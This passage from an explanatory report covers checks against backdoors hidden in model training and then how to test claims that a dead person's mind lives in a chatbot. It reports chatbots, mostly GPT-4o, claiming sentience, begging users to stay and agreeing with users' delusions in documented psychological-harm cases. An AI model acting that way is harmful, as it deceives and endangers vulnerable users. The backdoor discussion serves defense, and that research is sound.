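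The random numbers used in training need as much checking as the data. In Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions with access to weights, the dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and manipulates only the randomness. They suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove they were properly generated, or that several parties generate them together so that only one of them has to be honest. Choi and colleagues' scheme also restricts the trainer's choice by deriving the seed from a hash of the dataset.

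Controlling the build can't keep out a backdoor introduced through poisoned training data. But if the attacker can influence the model only through the labels in those data, Kaneko's result shows that the attacker can't protect the trigger rule cryptographically.

This kind of control has to begin before training, and exact replay makes training several times as expensive. Goldwasser and colleagues add that verifying the computation helps only when the customer has specified the training method. If the customer relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the method, a perfect record shows that the trainer followed it, but the method itself may be dishonest.

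## Assessing a claim that someone's mind or memory is in a model

A man who says that a chatbot "has my late wife in it" may have noticed that it gives her birthday correctly or writes the way she did. He may also mean that she herself is in it. His sentence could express at least five different claims, and each would require a different chain of physical events to be true.

| Claim | What must have happened | Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
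|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned from records of her | Her letters or posts, or texts about her, were in the training data | Extraction and ranking tests, with control models | Some record of her reached the weights | Little, unless there is a complete training record |
| It retains her past conversations | A service saved them and feeds them back, or a developer trained on them | Ask again without the saved text | Where the conversations are stored | That the model can't reach them in that setup |
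| It imitates her | Someone gave it examples or a description, in training or in the prompt | People who knew her try to pick out her real answers | The imitation is good | The imitation is poor, though records could still be there |
| It carries another AI system's persona | Someone trained it on that system's outputs, merged in its weights or pasted in a description | Remove the description, then test for descent and distillation | How the persona got there | That any remaining trace is too faint for these tests |
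| Her mind is present | Something captured whatever makes up her mind, and the model reproduces it | No agreed test exists, but an examiner can look for a process that could have done this | Depends on a theory of mind | The same, unless no such process took place |

### Finding where a memory is stored

An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the weights file is identical before and after it. If a chatbot mentions something that a user told it last month, the service has probably saved the earlier text and put it in the prompt. Retrieval software can also add text it finds in documents or on the web, and whoever runs the service can add hidden instructions that describe a character. A fact from any of these sources looks the same in the reply as a fact from the weights.

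An examiner can separate them by removing one source at a time:

1. Save the existing conversations. If the model is open-weight, hash its weight files before and after a session. Matching hashes show that the session left nothing in them.
2. Ask about the remembered detail in the usual setup.
3. Ask again from a new account, with saved memory and web search switched off.
4. If the weights are public, run them on a machine with no network connection, no instructions and no earlier text.

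If the detail disappears at step 3, it came from the saved text or a search. If it still appears after step 4, either it is in the weights or the model guessed it. With most commercial chatbots the examiner can't reach step 4, so hidden instructions remain a possible source. Users in the European Union can ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which may include the saved text.

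Dates can also rule out a claim. If a developer published a model's weights in March and the hashes still match, nothing typed in May can be in them. But the developer may train a later version on users' conversations, so the examiner has to know which version the person used.

Users can also transfer a persona as text. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality. The user pasted the message into successive conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". An examiner could give the same message to an unrelated model. If a similar character appears, the message and the model's general ability to play a part are enough to explain it.

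If the persona appears without any such text, the examiner should check whether the model was trained on the other system's outputs. Those outputs may not mention the persona, because traits can pass through unrelated data when both models were built from the same base.

### How close an imitation can get

In 2023 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of another philosopher, Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then they asked people to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Experts on his work were right about 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than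 chance.

Dennett was alive and answering the questions himself, so nobody had reason to think his mind had moved into GPT-3. If the experiment had taken place after his death in 2024, some people might have been tempted to believe it had, even though the weights and the answers could have been exactly the same.

Later work has imitated ordinary people without training a model on them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the current version of the study, the researchers put each person's interview and survey answers into the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as that person. They tested it on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey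 of American attitudes, and left that person's answers to those questions out of the prompt.

| Source of the predicted answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given the person's age, race and similar details | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees, given survey answers and demographic details | 72.6% |
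| Claude, given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned and given the interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer scored 59.3%, and people scored 79.5% against their own earlier answers. Claude scored 72.8%, which is about two thirds of the way between them (13.5 of 20.2 percentage points). Claude's score is also about 92% of what people scored, but that figure makes the copy sound nearly complete because it ignores the 59.3% baseline. The interviews and surveys also didn't help Claude predict what people would do in economic games played for real money.

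The decision trees did almost exactly as well as Claude. They are branching yes-or-no rules fitted to other participants' answers, and hardly anyone would suggest that they contain a person. The fine-tuned Qwen model did best, but the researchers always tested it on people who were not in its training data. Its weights had therefore learned only from other people, and all its information about the person it was imitating was in the prompt. The average interview transcript was about 6,500 words.

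Good answers alone can't establish what produced them, as a 1981 thought experiment by Ned Block shows. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the machine he imagined, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had written in advance a good answer to anything a judge might ask. It would converse as well as a person by looking up each reply. No one could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. Language models also don't work this way, since their weights can hold only a small part of their training text. Blockhead therefore doesn't prove that language models lack understanding.

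Models often produce new phrases. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) notes in an appendix that Google searches failed to find many of the more striking phrases from its philosophical conversations with chatbots. A model that has picked up someone's style can write sentences in it that the person never wrote, so the chatbot could produce phrases that the man believes only his wife would have thought of.

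### Twenty sealed questions

Private knowledge seems like better evidence than style, and an examiner can test it properly:

1. A relative who won't take part in the session writes 20 questions about the person, each with four plausible answers. The relative avoids anything already mentioned in the chats.
2. A second person shuffles the answers, seals the correct list and publishes its hash, so that nobody can change it later.
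3. Someone who doesn't know the answers puts each question to the model in a new session, so that the wording of a follow-up can't give anything away.
4. The examiner gives the same questions to several unrelated models and to people who never met her.
5. Everyone agrees on the passing score before anyone opens the list.

Guessing should get about 5 right. The probability of getting at least 17 is

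(1140 × 3³ + 190 × 3² + 20 × 3 + 1) ÷ 4²⁰ = 32,551 ÷ 1,099,511,627,776

or about 3 in 100 million. The numbers 1140, 190 and 20 are the ways of choosing which 17, 18 or 19 questions the model gets right, and each wrong answer can be any of three.

That calculation assumes the model can't do better than random guessing. In practice, it may infer that an Irish woman born in 1938 was more likely to have been called Mary than Tiffany. If the controls in step 4 get 40% right, the chance of scoring 17 or more rises to about 1 in 21,000. This is still strong evidence against luck, but about 1,600 times weaker than the first figure.

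Suppose the questions are hard enough that 25% is the right baseline for guessing, and that a model with access to the facts would score at least 17 about 65% of the time. The likelihood ratio for having the information over guessing is then 0.65 ÷ 0.00000003, or about 22 million. But a model with access to her diary should do about as well as a model that somehow contained her mind. If both would score at least 17 about 65% of the time, the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, so the score doesn't favor either. The examiner should therefore check whether the model had access to a diary.

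A low score is more informative about the mind than a high one. Someone who can answer 90% of questions about her own life has only about 2 chances in 10 billion of getting 6 or fewer right out of 20. The man could reply that only fragments of her survived, or that the company's filters block her answers. Either would explain the low score, but then her presence would no longer predict a high score, so a high score on another day could be only weak evidence that she is there.

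Asking about things the person knew but nobody ever recorded doesn't solve the problem, because the examiner can score an answer only if someone or something else holds the right one, and then it could have leaked. In 1948 the British psychologist Robert Thouless found a way around this for a test of whether people survive death. He published encrypted messages and kept the keys in his head, so that if a medium produced a key after he died, it would be hard to explain without survival.

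A living person could do the same today by memorizing six words chosen at random from a list of 7,776 and publishing only their hash. There are about 2 × 10²³ possible combinations, so a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 7,000 years to try them all. If a model produced the six words after the person died, the examiner would first suspect that she had written them down or typed them into an infected computer, but ordinary letters and posts would no longer explain the result. The test is useless for most claims because it has to begin while the person is alive.

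### The model's own testimony

A chatbot may tell a widower that it is his wife. In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed that a chatbot's statements about itself are best understood as role play. When the widower speaks to the chatbot as his wife, the most probable next line is often one that she would say.

"Role play with large language models" gives the example of the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and sticks to it, but a model may not have picked anything. If a user asks for the final answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. An examiner can test a supposed memory the same way. If a chatbot mentions a childhood dog, the examiner can return to that point in the conversation and ask for the dog's name 50 times. If the answers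 vary among Rex, Bella and Toby, there is probably no stored memory behind them. A steady answer is weaker evidence of a memory than it seems, because the model may simply assign one name a high probability.

As a second control, the examiner invents a woman, gives the model as much information about her as it had about the man's wife, and addresses the model as her in the same affectionate way. If the model's output says it is the invented woman just as confidently, its statement that it is the man's wife has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

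Recent experiments do suggest that models can sometimes report on what is happening inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by putting a known "thought" into a model:

1. Record the model's activations while it reads text in capital letters, and subtract its activations on an ordinary text. The difference represents the concept "all caps".
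2. Tell the model that someone may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the difference to its activations in some trials and not in others.
4. Check whether the model reports an injected thought only when there is one, and whether it names the right concept.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of the trials where the injection had a suitable strength and position. They almost never reported a thought when none had been injected, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In the successful trials, the model mentioned the intrusion at once, before it had written anything that could have given it the answer. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the model may have made up the other details it gave, such as that the thought felt unnaturally intense.

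Other researchers have repeated the basic result with open-weight models, so outsiders can check it, but they disagree about the cause. A model might represent its own state, or it might only detect that the text looks odd given the altered activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites a 2026 experiment in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, so the 20% rate may reflect how developers train these models more than what the models could learn to do.

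The wording of the prompt has a large effect too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its internal activations showed signs of detecting the injection. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, improving from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information out of a possible 3.17 or so.

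These results make a chatbot's denials less useful as evidence, since the Qwen model's usual "no" was often wrong, but they don't make its claims to be someone's wife more believable. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes. In Lindsey's example, a model accurately calls itself a transformer, but only because its developer trained it to. Even a model with perfect introspection could report only that something like a memory was active, not whether it came from a woman's brain, her emails or a paragraph in the prompt. People with false memories have the same difficulty identifying where they came from.

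What a chatbot says about itself also changes from one model to the next. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), human raters read conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. One rater noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and begged the user to stay, while another noted that GPT-5 had calmed the user's more delusional impulses and avoided claiming to be conscious. If such claims stop when a company updates its chatbot, they probably depended on how the company had trained the earlier model.

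### People who became convinced

The Human Line Project, a support organization, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). In many of the published cases, the user believes that the chatbot has awakened. Detailed accounts of people convinced that a model contains a particular dead person seem to be much rarer.

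Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and did so at least once in all but one of the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, it was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. Some users invented coded messages to check whether a new session was still "their" chatbot, and many feared that the company would erase it. One believed that the company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back. The logs also record a suicide, apparently by the same man, during an exchange with the chatbot.

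The researchers had another language model label the messages. Its labels agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time in a sample of 560, so the percentages are approximate. The researchers also chose logs that showed signs of delusion, so the figures don't measure how common such conversations are.

Doctors have begun to publish individual cases of delusions involving chatbots. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages on her phone. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the chatbot's replies suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had stopped sleeping, so the chatbot may have been only one of several causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in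 which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

All of these investigators worked from chat logs, not from weights. Logs are often the best evidence because they can show the user supplying a name or personal detail that the chatbot later "remembers", which an examiner who had only the weights would miss.

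It would be unfair to treat the users as simply gullible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models a perfectly rational user whose chatbot tends to agree with them. Even this user can become very confident of something false. Limiting the chatbot to facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, presumably because the chatbot can still be selective about which facts it mentions.

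### What copying a mind would take

The most developed proposal for putting a human mind in a computer is whole brain emulation, which would copy a brain's structure in enough detail to reproduce what it does. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Most participants in their workshop thought an emulation would have to include at least individual neurons and the changing state of their connections, and perhaps the chemistry inside the cells. Scanning a brain for this would require a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

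For the simplest version that might capture an individual, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each:

10¹⁵ × 8 bytes = 8,000 TB

This is more than 13,000 times the size of Kimi K2.7 Code. The microscope images would take up far more space, about a billion terabytes.

However, file size alone doesn't rule out a mind. The roadmap also lists much lower estimates of what a brain holds. One from 1986, based on how fast people learn and forget, is about 1.5 billion bits for a lifetime, or 190 MB, which would fit easily in a small language model. The better argument against the claim is that nobody measured the person's brain. An emulation starts with a scan of a particular brain, whereas a language model starts with random weights and is trained on text. The text contains a good deal of information about what a person chose to write, but very little about the connections between her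 neurons.

Scanning technology is also far from able to map a whole human brain. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is possible at all. A claim that a present-day model contains an emulated person would therefore need evidence of a secret project far ahead of published research, including evidence that a brain was preserved and scanned.

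### Would the copy be conscious, and would it be her?

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish three achievements: an emulation that people who knew the original can't tell apart from her, one that has conscious experiences, and one that is a continuation of the same person. They say it isn't obvious how these are related. A chatbot that fools the widower comes close to the first, at least with him.

Whether an emulation would be conscious depends on what minds are. Functionalists define a mental state by how it responds to inputs, affects other states and leads to action. On this view, silicon can have a mind if it carries out the right processes. A well-known argument involves replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. She would keep behaving normally, and it is hard to say at which neuron her experience would stop.

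On biological views, consciousness depends on features of living brains that a computer doesn't reproduce. John Searle argued that a simulated brain would not think, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Functionalists reply that some things, such as calculations, are still real when simulated. No experiment has settled whether thought is one of them. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that a conscious emulation is possible only if different physical materials can produce the same mental states.

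Even a conscious copy of someone might not be that person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars, with all the traveller's memories, intentions and traits. According to the psychological view of identity, overlapping chains of such connections make someone the same person over time, so the traveller seems to have survived. But the machine could also leave the original body unharmed, or make two replicas. Since two people can't both be identical to one, Parfit concluded that what matters is the continuation of these psychological connections, not identity, and that they can continue in more than one copy. A model file raises the same problem, because thousands of computers can run the same weights at once, each in a different conversation.

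Animalists, such as Eric Olson, reject the psychological view. They think a person is a living organism, and an organism can't become a file.

| View | A language model trained on her letters | A faithful emulation of her brain |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist view of mind | It might have some kind of mind, but nothing suggests that it would be hers | It would be conscious |
| Biological view of mind | It has no mind | It has no mind, however well it behaves |
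| Psychological view of identity | It has too few of her memories and intentions to be her | It could be her, though copies are a problem |
| Animalism | It isn't her | It isn't her, even if it is conscious |

The views disagree sharply about emulation, but almost all of them imply that the woman is not in an ordinary language model. One exception is the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, who argues that software built from enough of a person's digital records could be a "mindclone" that continues her identity. Anyone who accepts this has to say how many records are enough. Part of what connects a person psychologically to who she was yesterday is the many memories she never mentioned to anyone, and letters can't supply those.

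### Answering the person who asks

An examiner can confirm any of the first four claims with ordinary evidence. A complete, verified training record that starts from random weights and includes nothing by or about the wife would make it very improbable that the weights hold anything of hers. Replaying the training exactly would also address the worry, discussed earlier, that someone hid a second network in the file. Few commercial developers provide such a record, so the examiner will often have to rely on dates, control models and the chat logs. Whether the model has any experience of its own and whether a future emulation could be the same person both depend on unsettled theory. The examiner should say so without suggesting that the wife's presence in the model is an open question in the same way.

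An accurate report to the widower might read: "The app saved 214 of your messages, and it gets her birthday from one of them. When we ran the same model without those messages, its answers included no facts about her. It writes like her because you gave it her emails. We found nothing else of hers, and we know of no process that could have put her mind there. Nobody can yet prove whether a model like this feels anything."

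Some common replies are less accurate. "It's just autocomplete" describes how the model produces text, but it doesn't answer the man's question about how the chatbot knew the birthday. "We can't rule it out" is true of almost any claim and sounds like partial confirmation.

The man may be partly right. If the chatbot learned from his wife's emails, some of its phrases do come from her. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose wife died young, wrote in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) that a coarse copy of a person can live on in the minds of those who loved her. A language model trained on a few hundred emails is a much poorer candidate for holding such a copy than a husband of many years, but a widower who says there is "something of her" in its sentences may mean only that it holds one.

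It helps if the examiner and the person making the claim agree on the test and the passing score before the first question. The examiner shouldn't ask the chatbot to talk the person out of the belief, since it may agree with them again a day later. Nobody should delete the conversations to prove a point, because they are evidence and because someone who believes a person is inside the model may experience the deletion as a death.

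If the man has stopped sleeping, given up his medication or cut off his family, he needs to see a doctor before anyone runs the test. If he talks about joining his wife or punishing the company he believes holds her, the people around him should contact a crisis line or the emergency services at once. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that the condition arises when a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's tendency to agree and to invent things, though they call this explanation provisional.
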